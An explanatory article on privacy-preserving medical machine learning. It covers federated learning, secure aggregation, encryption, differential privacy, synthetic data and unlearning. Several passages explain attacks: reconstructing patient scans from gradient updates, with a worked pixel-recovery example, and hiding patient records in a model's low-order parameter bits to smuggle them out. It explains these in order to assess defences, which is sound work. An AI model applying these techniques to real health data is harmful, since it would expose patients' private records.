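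*Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (Tölle, Garthe and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight German university hospitals formed a federation to analyse 8,104 heart CT scans. The models had to find landmarks that doctors use to plan a valve replacement. With federated training, one type of model located the main landmarks with an average error of 3.75 mm at hospitals where it had not trained, compared with 4.27 mm for models trained at single hospitals. Federated training made the same type of model worse at outlining calcium deposits but improved another type. Only some of the hospitals had labelled the calcium. The data scientists couldn't open other hospitals' scans to check the labels, so they looked for landmarks in anatomically odd positions.

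In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues, 2026), three other German hospitals trained a model to outline bowel cancer on tissue slides. The federated model scored 0.754 for overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect, and a model trained on pooled data scored 0.719. Training used only 12 cases, all from public data, so the test shows that the connection worked but provides little evidence of accuracy. The software gets through hospital firewalls without changes to their settings, and medical staff can install it without the IT department. Its developers present this easy installation as a benefit, but hospitals that have just discovered staff uploading records to unapproved AI tools may see it as a risk.

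Federated learning also does not remove differences in how hospitals record data. Sheikhalishahi's team converted all five databases to one format and kept only periods of care that had at least 30% of the values. That rule excluded 6.7% of the periods from Amsterdam and 86.7% of those from Bern.

Small hospitals have the most to gain from training together. Five hospitals in the kidney study had too few cases to train their own model, and the federated model reached an AUC above 0.80 at three of them. The first few partners also matter most, since going from one hospital to four gave about half of the improvement of going from one to 23. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) also found that small hospitals benefited most. Among 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals, the substantial gains were concentrated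 in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

### How an update can reveal a scan

A hospital's update depends on its patients' data, so someone who has both the model and the update can try to work backwards to that data. Researchers call this gradient inversion, because the gradient is the set of parameter changes that training calculates from the data. Whoever runs the server is best placed to try it.

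The attacker starts with a guess, such as an image of random noise, and calculates the update it would produce. They compare this with the hospital's real update, change the image slightly to make the two more alike, and repeat this thousands of times. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, write the task as a search for the image x that minimises

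d(g(x), g\*)

where g(x) is the update from the guess, g\* is the hospital's real update and d measures the difference between them.

With some models, an attacker can recover a scan from the update without a search. Suppose the model's first layer is "fully connected", meaning that each unit receives every pixel. When one scan activates a unit, the gradient for each of the unit's weights is the corresponding pixel's value multiplied by some number c. The gradient for the unit's bias, a constant added to its input, is c. If a scan has three pixels, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and c is 0.3, the update contains 0.06, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.3. Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives the exact pixels.

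Hospitals usually train on batches of scans, which mixes the scans. If a second scan with pixels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 activates the same unit with a c of 0.1, the division gives 0.35, 0.70 and 0.45, which matches neither patient. But the first scan may be the only one to activate some other unit. If so, the attacker can recover it from that unit, calculate what it added to the mixture, subtract that and recover the second scan.

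### Where reconstruction works and where it fails

In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) repeated this subtraction until few or no images were left. A server that only observed training, without altering it, recovered 94% to 100% of everyday photographs in batches of up to 128. On many datasets, a server that altered the model's first layer recovered more than 90% of several hundred records at once. The attack also recovered all 64 records in a batch of tabular data.

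It needs a fully connected first layer and an update from a single batch. Image models usually begin with a different kind of layer, and in ordinary federated learning each hospital trains on many batches before sending an update. Models of laboratory values more often begin with a fully connected layer. The HIV study used fully connected networks, for instance, but it would have met the second condition only if its hospitals had sent an update after every batch.

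Valadi and colleagues found that reconstructing images from modern image models was unlikely if the server was honest, even when the hospital trained on one image at a time and the attacker knew its label. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout, a company that makes federated learning software. Their conclusion doesn't cover dishonest servers or attackers who already know what the images generally look like. The second exclusion matters in medicine because chest X-rays look much alike, and earlier attacks on medical images relied heavily on such knowledge. However, an attacker who starts from a typical chest X-ray might produce a convincing image that isn't Anna's.

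Attacks on image models are still improving. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tests them on vision transformers, a common type of image model that hospitals could adapt by training a small add-on. With batches of four images, a new technique raised the similarity between reconstructed and real images from 0.126 to 0.628, where 1 means identical. The technique helped much less with batches of 16 or 32.

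Text can leak as well. Aroua and colleagues cite an attack that recovered substantial portions of a language model's training text from a single update, so a hospital that trains on clinical notes can't assume that results from image models apply to its own model.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two health care providers trained a model together to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that one participant might reconstruct private information from the other's model weights, though not easily. The project did not continue. The researchers think that fear of such reconstruction can end useful projects too early, and they report that Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning.

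Hospitals can make it harder to reconstruct patient data from their updates by training on large batches and sending updates less often. They can also inspect each model they receive, since a dishonest server's changes are often detectable. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) describes a further defence, tested on several types of medical image.

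### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the total of the hospitals' updates, so it doesn't need to read the individual ones. In secure aggregation, every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, or mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

In the earlier example, the parameter rose by 0.40 at Anna's hospital, 0.20 at the second and 0.10 at the third. Multiplying each change by that hospital's number of X-rays gives 400, 600 and 600. Suppose the first and second hospitals share the mask 730, the first and third share 512, and the second and third share 148.

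| Hospital | Weighted change | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 400 | +730 +512 | 1,642 |
| Second | 600 | −730 +148 | 18 |
| Third | 600 | −512 −148 | −60 |
| Total | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |

The server receives 1,642, 18 and −60, which reveal almost nothing about any one hospital. The masks cancel when the server adds these numbers, leaving a total of 1,600. Dividing that by 10,000 gives a change of 0.16, so the parameter moves from 0.50 to 0.66 as before. If a hospital loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel, so practical systems let the other hospitals reconstruct the missing masks.

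*Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that two versions of the method maintained accuracy on four medical datasets with minimal extra computing.

Secure aggregation does not hide the total, which matters when few hospitals take part. If the second and third hospitals cooperate, they can subtract their combined 1,200 from 1,600 and learn that Anna's hospital contributed 400. In a project with only two hospitals, like the Swedish pilot, each can always work out the other's contribution this way. An attacker could also try to reconstruct scans from the total, since it acts like the update from one very large batch. They would not know which hospital a scan came from.

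Masking also stops the server from checking individual updates, so if a participant sends a harmful update to sabotage the model, the server can't easily tell who sent it.

### Encrypted computation and protected hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. As a simple analogy, 2³ × 2⁵ = 2⁸, so someone given the two powers can multiply them to add the exponents 3 and 5. Real systems use mathematics that makes it infeasible to work out the hidden numbers. Each hospital encrypts its update, the server computes the weighted average without decrypting anything, and the hospitals decrypt the result. In *Federated Security for Privacy Preservation of Healthcare Data in Edge-Cloud Environments*, they must decrypt it together. If every hospital held the same complete key, one of them could give it to the server and expose all the others' updates.

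Homomorphic encryption can slow training about fifteenfold, according to *Putting the I in AML*, a review of AI in leukaemia. At that rate, the German bowel cancer model, which took 2.5 hours to train, would have needed about a day and a half. The delay also depends on the encryption system. In *An Explainable Federated Intrusion Detection Framework for SDN*, which concerns attacks on computer networks, combining encrypted updates from 12 participants took 25 seconds with one system and 98 seconds with another that divided the key among them. The time increases with the number of participants and the size of the update, so a large medical model could take far longer.

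Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random parts. Anna's hospital could split its 400 into 910, −260 and −250 and send each part to a computer run by a different organisation. The other hospitals do the same. Each computer adds up its parts, and the three results add up to 1,600. No computer learns any hospital's number unless all three organisations collude. The method can also handle a whole training run, but the computers have to exchange messages each time they multiply two secret numbers. Training a neural network involves billions of multiplications, so this is usually much slower than ordinary training, especially over a slow connection.

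Protected hardware uses a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed area while working on it. Aroua and colleagues explain that this keeps the data confidential even if an attacker controls the operating system. A hospital could therefore send Anna's X-ray to a cloud company whose administrators can't look at it. Before the hospital sends anything, the chip can also give it a signed statement of which program is running. The sealed area computes on decrypted data, so the delay is usually far smaller than with homomorphic encryption. But the hospital has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

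| Method | What it hides | From whom | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each hospital's update, but not the total | The server | Minimal in tests on medical data |
| Homomorphic encryption | Updates while the server combines them | The server | Training can be about 15 times slower |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each hospital's data or update | The computers that do the work, unless too many collude | High for training; depends on the connection |
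| Protected hardware | Data while a program uses it | The cloud company's staff and other software | Usually the smallest for a whole training run |

Reliable timings from working hospitals are hard to find for the last two methods, so a hospital considering them should ask for a trial with its own model and network.

### Bringing researchers to the data

A trusted research environment leaves the records where they are and gives approved researchers a secure place to analyse them. The researchers log in and work with the data on the environment's computers, but can't download it. Someone checks whether a result could identify a patient before it leaves the environment. NHS England's platform for Foresight and UK Biobank's online platform follow this model, though UK Biobank didn't check the files researchers exported.

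Checkers have workable rules for ordinary results. They can refuse a table that describes fewer than, say, ten people. They also compare results, because two tables that are harmless separately can reveal something together. If one table counts 12 patients with HIV and another counts 11 after leaving out Anna's village, a neighbour may be able to guess who the twelfth is. Graphs need checking too, because a survival curve drops each time a patient dies, so a curve for a handful of people can show when one of them died. The Cancer AI Alliance is testing an AI tool that draws these curves within seconds of being asked in plain language. If researchers can produce hundreds of results a day, checking them by hand becomes impractical.

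A trained model is much harder to check than a table, because it can have millions of parameters and nobody can tell by reading them whether they contain a patient's details. Knowing the type of model helps a little. Some simple methods store training records and compare new patients with them, so a checker should refuse to release those models. For a neural network, the checker has to attack the model and see whether it reveals patient details. A careful test like the one by Knolle and colleagues takes too much computation for large models, and even if a model passes, a better attack might still succeed.

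A dishonest researcher could also use a model to smuggle data out. By changing the last four binary digits of each parameter in a model with 50 million parameters, they could hide 25 megabytes, enough for about 10,000 clinical notes of 2,500 characters. The model would probably work as before. The people who took UK Biobank's data apparently disguised it as research results, and a model file would hide data better than a table.

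The safest option is to keep the model inside the environment and let outsiders send it questions. That limits its use in clinics, which need quick answers about new patients and may not want to send those patients' data to a research platform. Alternatively, the environment's staff could train the final model with code they have inspected. This would prevent smuggling but not memorisation.

Hospitals can combine these environments with federated learning, so that researchers send their analysis to several secure sites. *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, from Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform, describes a national system for analysing health data without moving it between institutions. The platform and its partners are still testing the system's privacy protections.

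### The finished model can still leak

All these methods protect records while hospitals train on or analyse them, but they don't change what the finished model has learned. If it has memorised Anna's X-ray, a membership inference attack works just as well whether the hospitals pooled their records, exchanged masked updates or trained on a protected chip. Knolle and colleagues write that federated learning and similar methods "provide no protection" against the attacks they studied. Reducing memorisation requires another method, such as differential privacy.

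Federated learning can increase the number of people who could try such an attack, because every hospital receives the model after each round, whereas a central developer could keep the early versions private. The law is also unsettled. If a model can be personal data under the GDPR, an update might be too, and *Putting the I in AML* notes that sending updates across borders raises unresolved questions.

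Hospitals still have good reasons to use these methods. Without a central database, thieves have one fewer copy of the records to steal. Updates are a much less attractive target than a database of complete records, because an attacker needs access to the training process and considerable skill to get anything from them, and may recover only a blurred image without a name.

A hospital that objects to a new use can also stop taking part, whereas one that has handed over copies of its records must rely on the recipient to delete them. The developer's engineers and contractors never need to look at a scan. Patients with rare diseases may benefit most, because their hospitals could never train a useful model alone and may not be allowed to send the records elsewhere.

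Federated learning takes considerable extra work. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists operational complexity, privacy risks and uneven accuracy among the trade-offs. Every site needs computers, staff and data in a common format. For two hospitals in the same country with a shared legal basis, a well-run research environment may be simpler and just as safe. For 20 hospitals in several countries, federated learning with secure aggregation is probably the better choice, since the masking adds so little overhead. The partners should also agree in advance who may receive the finished model and how they will test it for leaks, because each partner will have a copy once training ends.

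## Can added noise or synthetic records protect real patients?

Developers can limit what a model retains about any one patient by adding random noise during training, or they can publish artificial records in place of real ones. Adding noise provides a mathematical privacy guarantee, but a weak guarantee offers little protection, and strengthening it makes the model less accurate. Artificial records have no such guarantee unless the developer also adds noise when making them.

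### A limit on what one patient can change

A survey method from 1965 shows how added noise can protect individuals. Suppose a hospital asks patients whether they have used illegal drugs, and each patient secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A patient who has used drugs then says yes 75% of the time, and one who hasn't says yes 25% of the time. One patient's yes proves little about her, but the hospital can still estimate the overall rate. If a share p of patients has used drugs, about 0.25 + 0.5p of them will say yes, so if 30% say yes, p is about 10%.

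Differential privacy extends this to any computation. A randomised computation M is differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set of results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

P stands for probability. M could be a training program, D a dataset with Anna's X-ray and D′ the same dataset without it. S could be all the finished models that give her X-ray a high score. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much more likely such a model can be with her X-ray than without it. δ (delta) allows a small chance that this limit fails, and developers usually keep it below one divided by the number of records. In the coin survey, a yes is three times as likely from a drug user as from a non-user, so e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is 0.

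When δ is 0, an attacker's odds that Anna's record is in the data can rise by at most a factor of e^ε. The table shows the greatest certainty the attacker could reach.

| ε | e^ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

Privacy budgets add up across a patient's records. If Anna has five records in the dataset, each with a guarantee of ε = 1, her overall guarantee is a weaker ε = 5. The same happens if a hospital uses one X-ray to train five models, so someone has to track the total.

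No later analysis of a differentially private result can weaken its privacy guarantee, however good attacks become. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) contrasts this with k-anonymity, where two releases that are safe separately can together single a person out. But differential privacy doesn't hide general medical facts, so a model may still guess a patient's diagnosis from her symptoms even if she was never in the data. It also doesn't protect the original records if a thief gets into the hospital's systems.

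### Private training, step by step

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies and describe the usual training method, DP-SGD. The software repeats four steps:

1. It picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient (a set of parameter changes) for each one.
2. It clips the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a limit C. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same.
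3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It divides the total by the size of the batch and updates the model.

A separate program, called an accountant, tracks how much of the budget each round uses.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 records, C is 1 and the noise is typically about 1. Anna's X-ray can move the total by at most 1, so the noise hides her contribution. If all 1,000 records push in the same direction, they can move the total by 1,000, and the noise hardly matters. But a pattern that appears in only three records can move the total by at most 3, so the model may fail to learn that pattern.

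In their *Nature* study, Knolle's team added noise to the parameter updates and left the scans unchanged, although some press accounts said that differential privacy adds noise to patients' data. A hospital using this method therefore doesn't have to blur its images, but it still has to guard them. The coin survey does add noise to the data itself, and some developers use similar methods when patients don't trust whoever collects their answers.

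Another method is to divide patients' records among, say, 100 "teacher" models, which then vote on the diagnosis for each X-ray in a public collection. Each patient's data trained only one teacher, so it can change only one vote, and a little noise added to the count hides the change. The developer then trains a "student" model on the public X-rays and the noisy results, without using the private records.

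### Patients with several records

Knolle and colleagues tested whether private training protects the most exposed patients. They trained models on electrocardiograms and mammograms with different privacy budgets (ε) and attacked them as before. The attacks became less successful as ε got smaller.

A privacy guarantee for one record limits the AUC that an attack on that record can reach. In most of the tests, patients' AUCs stayed below this limit even though many patients had several records. At ε = 1, however, some patients' AUCs exceeded it. This was possible because the guarantee covered each record separately, while the attacker could try all of a patient's records. With about 18 mammograms per patient, a guarantee of ε = 1 per image weakens to about ε = 18 for a typical patient.

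The researchers conclude that fully preventing these attacks requires a privacy guarantee for each patient. The training software would have to limit the combined influence of all of a patient's records, so it needs to know which records belong to the same person. Nobody can train with such a guarantee on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from Vietnam, because it has no patient identifiers, though a random code for each patient would have been enough.

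### The cost in accuracy

The largest recent test used 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained models to recognise conditions such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Each model started from either random parameters or a model already trained on other images. The table gives the average AUC, and the last column shows how much the AUC fell for the lowest-scoring age group or sex.

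| Starting point | AUC without noise | AUC at ε ≤ 1 | Fall in the lowest-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.059 |
| Chest X-rays, with private training | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.093 |
| Photographs without labels | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.156 |
| Photographs with labels | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.177 |
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.114 |

Even the best private model made more mistakes. Its average sensitivity fell from 81.0% to 77.9%, and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell from 78.1% to 72.1%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a given condition, it would miss about 22 of them instead of 19 and raise about 251 false alarms instead of 197. A looser privacy budget barely helped this model, since its average AUC was still about 0.83 at ε ≤ 9.

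The loss was much larger when the dataset was small and the model's starting point was poor. On VinDr-CXR, which provided 12,000 X-rays for training, the score of the model first trained on labelled photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594 at ε ≤ 1.

The good results in the first row depend on a model that had already learned to recognise the same five labels from 153,255 X-rays of other patients, so it had little left to learn from the new ones. A hospital working on a rare disease may not find such a model. The other patients also had no protection, because the model learned from their scans without added noise. Adding noise at that stage too, with an ε of about 8, gives the results in the second row. Hospitals can recover some accuracy by training only a small add-on to the existing model. On the two collections where Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried this, it cut the accuracy loss by about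 half.

Accuracy can fall further with other kinds of data. The journal version of the review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, includes a skin-image model whose accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3.

Figures for models trained on clinical notes are hard to find. For general language models, Cyffers estimates that those trained with differential privacy are about five years behind those trained without it, and mentions one private model with a guarantee of ε = 2. That is a long lag in this field, but a hospital that only wants to sort referral letters may not need the newest abilities.

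### Small groups

*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that the noise lowers accuracy most for under-represented groups. Clipping and noise weaken patterns that appear in only a few records. In the chest X-ray study, patients aged 70 and over usually had the lowest scores. The gap between the best and worst age groups widened slightly for three of the four pretrained models. It narrowed for the fourth, which was pretrained on labelled photographs, but only because that model became much worse for everyone.

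Evidence on whether differential privacy affects some patient groups more than others is limited and mixed. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that compared groups. In one of them, on speech disorders, the noise harmed some age groups more than others. An earlier study of a large chest X-ray collection found that private training mostly did not widen gaps by age or sex. The new X-ray study couldn't examine race because its patient lists didn't include it.

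The groups that Knolle's team found most exposed, such as patients on Medicaid, may gain the most privacy from the noise but also lose the most accuracy. Developers should therefore report results for each group at the privacy budget they actually use. They should include the accuracy for the worst-off group as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can be small even when the model is inaccurate for everyone.

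### Does a large ε protect anyone?

Most of the medical studies in the review used an ε of about 5 to 10. At ε = 8, the guarantee on its own would allow an attacker to go from 50% to 99.97% certainty. Even an ε of 2.2 means that 90% of answers are true in a survey like the one with coins. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic data, calls the worst-case guarantee at large ε "nearly vacuous" and notes that the 2020 US census used an ε of about 19.6. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, as warning that sound reasoning about the guarantee "becomes unsound when ε is large". It also raises the concern that organisations could use the label "differential privacy" to suggest protection they don't provide.

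Cyffers replies that any honest measure of privacy risk is hard to interpret, and that people who reject differential privacy for this reason often choose methods that guarantee nothing. She shows that the meaning of ε depends on what the attacker has to guess. Suppose people answer a survey with one of 3,790 emoji instead of yes or no. At the coin survey's ε of 1.1, the reported emoji would be a random wrong one 99.92% of the time. ε would have to be about 9.3 for the reported emoji to be right 75% of the time, as answers are in the coin survey.

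*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) measures the privacy budget with ρ, a number related to ε that limits how much information the result can contain about one record. A ρ of about 1.05 guarantees ε = 8 with a δ of 1 in 100,000. Membership attacks fail when ρ is far below 1 and can succeed when it is far above 1. To reconstruct a record, an attacker needs a ρ of roughly d, the number of independent values in the record.

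If a record's d values vary independently along bell curves, their result means that an attacker's average squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times the error from guessing the average record. A 64-by-64-pixel image has 4,096 values, so with ρ at 1.05 the attacker's error would be at least 99.9% of the error from guessing. The pixels of real X-rays are far from independent, but even if only 100 numbers described the differences between X-rays, the minimum would be about 98%. The limit applies to any attack, including one by someone who has all the other training records. The researchers also built an attack that succeeds once ρ is well above d, though they proved this only for a simple linear model and tested it on everyday photographs.

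The same calculation shows that the 99.97% is misleading, because it is a ceiling that an attacker would reach only with very unlikely results. If the noise follows a bell curve, ρ is 1.05 and a person has a 50% chance of being in the data, the best possible membership attack correctly identifies whether that person is in it about 77% of the time on average. That is far better for the patient than 99.97%, but it is still a real leak, since guessing would be right only 50% of the time.

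Experiments give some support to both sides. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite work on medical images in which large privacy budgets barely reduced accuracy and still prevented reconstruction. However, *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) describes an attack on random forests that recovered training records clearly better than guessing, even at ε = 1 or 5. The attack used non-medical data in tables, where each record has far fewer values to reconstruct than a scan.

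The values of ε and δ also don't fully describe the privacy risk. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can learn more from one system than from another with the same ε and δ. The paper also covers systems in which each person chooses a privacy budget. If many patients choose strict protection, the software uses their records less often and the others' records more often, which can increase the risk to the remaining patients without breaking anyone's formal guarantee. People who coordinated their choices could exploit this, and the attack worked against 62% of the people targeted.

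A sensible privacy budget (ε) depends on what the patient needs to hide. For a model trained on a large hospital's ordinary chest X-rays, an ε of 8 may be enough, because it can stop anyone from rebuilding a scan. For a model trained only on an HIV clinic's patients, the developer also has to hide who was in the training data, which takes a small ε for each patient. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* describes the choice of budget as a matter of policy. In most projects the developer makes that choice alone, although an ethics board could ask to see the model's accuracy and the success of attacks at several budgets before approving one.

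### How synthetic records are made

A generator learns the patterns in real records and produces artificial records with similar patterns. The simplest kind calculates the average of each measurement and how the measurements vary together, then draws random records with the same averages and relationships. A variational autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the record from them. It can then turn new random numbers into new records. For scans, developers mostly use diffusion models or pairs of competing networks.

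Khosravi and colleagues describe another option, "model as a dataset", in which a hospital shares the generator and recipients make their own images. They also cite work in which adding synthetic images of minorities and patients with rare diseases narrowed a model's performance gap between groups by 40%.

Synthetic data appeals to researchers partly for legal reasons. *Pioneering new paths* (Seiler and Ritter, 2024) suggests that it could bypass the GDPR and HIPAA because it doesn't correspond to a real patient. That is too optimistic as a general rule, since image generators have produced near-copies of their training scans. Suppose Anna is the only patient in a dataset with both tuberculosis and a rare blood disease. A generator trained on that dataset might produce a record of a 47-year-old woman with both diseases and a blood pressure slightly different from Anna's. The record wouldn't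 be an exact copy, but a colleague who knew about Anna's blood disease could learn from it that she has tuberculosis.

Adding noise while training the generator avoids this problem, within the limits of the chosen ε. The hospital can then publish any number of synthetic records without using up more of the privacy budget, because generating them doesn't require the patients' data again.

### How to test them

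Many developers measure the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one. If the synthetic records are much closer to the records used in training than to other real records, the generator has probably copied some of the training records. But the result depends on how the software measures distance. A synthetic record could differ from Anna's in 20 routine blood values and still contain her two diagnoses.

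A membership inference attack tests the risk more directly. Here the attacker works from the published synthetic data instead of a model's answers.

Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, compared the two tests on 11 generators. The data covered the activity of 978 genes in tumours from about 1,000 breast cancer patients and about 5,000 patients with various cancers. Greater distance sometimes went with lower risk and sometimes higher, depending on the attack and how the researchers scored it. They concluded that distance alone is not a reliable measure of privacy.

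To measure usefulness, the researchers trained a classifier on the synthetic data to identify cancer type, tested it on real patients, and compared its score with that of a classifier trained on real data. The table shows five of the generators. A usefulness of 100% means the synthetic data worked as well as the real data. The last column gives the AUC of the most successful attack.

| Generator | Usefulness, 1,000 patients | Usefulness, 5,000 patients | AUC of the best attack |
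|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and relationships (MVN) | 100% | 100% | Up to 0.57 |
| Variational autoencoder (CVAE) | 98% | 99% | Up to 0.91 |
| CVAE with private training, ε = 4 | 47% | 78% | About 0.5 |
| Noisy counts (DP-PGM), ε = 4 | 85% | 91% | About 0.5 |
| Competing networks for tables (CTGAN) | 33% | 9% | About 0.5 |

Private training removed nearly all the measurable risk from the variational autoencoder, but it also made the data much less useful, especially with the smaller group of patients. DP-PGM did better. It adds noise to counts of how often single values and pairs of values occur, then builds records that fit those counts. Its records were good enough to tell cancers apart, but the breast cancer records lost every strong link between the activity of two genes, so a biologist could learn almost nothing from them about how genes work together.

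CTGAN resisted these attacks because it had learned almost nothing. A company could truthfully advertise such data as safe even though it has little use, so buyers should ask about both usefulness and risk. The simplest generator did surprisingly well on both measures, though it offers no formal guarantee. Its result also may not apply to ordinary medical records, where diagnoses and dates don't follow bell curves as closely as gene activity does.

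When Öztürk and colleagues also raised ε from 1 to 50, the data generally became more useful, while the attacks stayed close to guessing. This supports the view that a large ε can protect people in practice. But these attackers had only the published data and could not query the generator, and the AUC is an average that can hide a few exposed patients. *SoK* reports that membership attacks on two other private generators kept getting stronger as ε rose to 1,000.

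### Removing a patient from a trained model

If Anna withdraws her consent, the hospital can delete her X-ray from the training set, but the X-ray may still influence the trained model. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence.

The only complete way to remove the influence of Anna's scan is to train the model again from the beginning without the scan. The new model can't have memorised an X-ray it never processed, but retraining a large model may cost millions, and patients will keep withdrawing. A developer can reduce the cost by dividing the patients among, for example, ten smaller models from the start and combining their outputs. It then has to retrain only the model that used Anna's scan. But each model learns from fewer patients, which is a particular problem for rare diseases.

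Faster methods adjust the existing parameters until the model behaves as if it had never trained on her scan. For most large models, nobody can prove that this worked. The developer can run a membership test afterwards, but a better attack might still find a trace of the scan. Someone with both the old and new versions of the model can also compare their answers, which may reveal whose data the developer removed.

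Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the old model that clinics have already downloaded, or synthetic records made with it. A consent form could explain this limit, along with the hospital's commitment to stop using the patient's records in new training and to retrain existing models on a stated schedule. Private training with a small ε helps because it limits Anna's influence on the original model and therefore on every copy. Some influence can remain, so private training may not satisfy a legal right to erasure.
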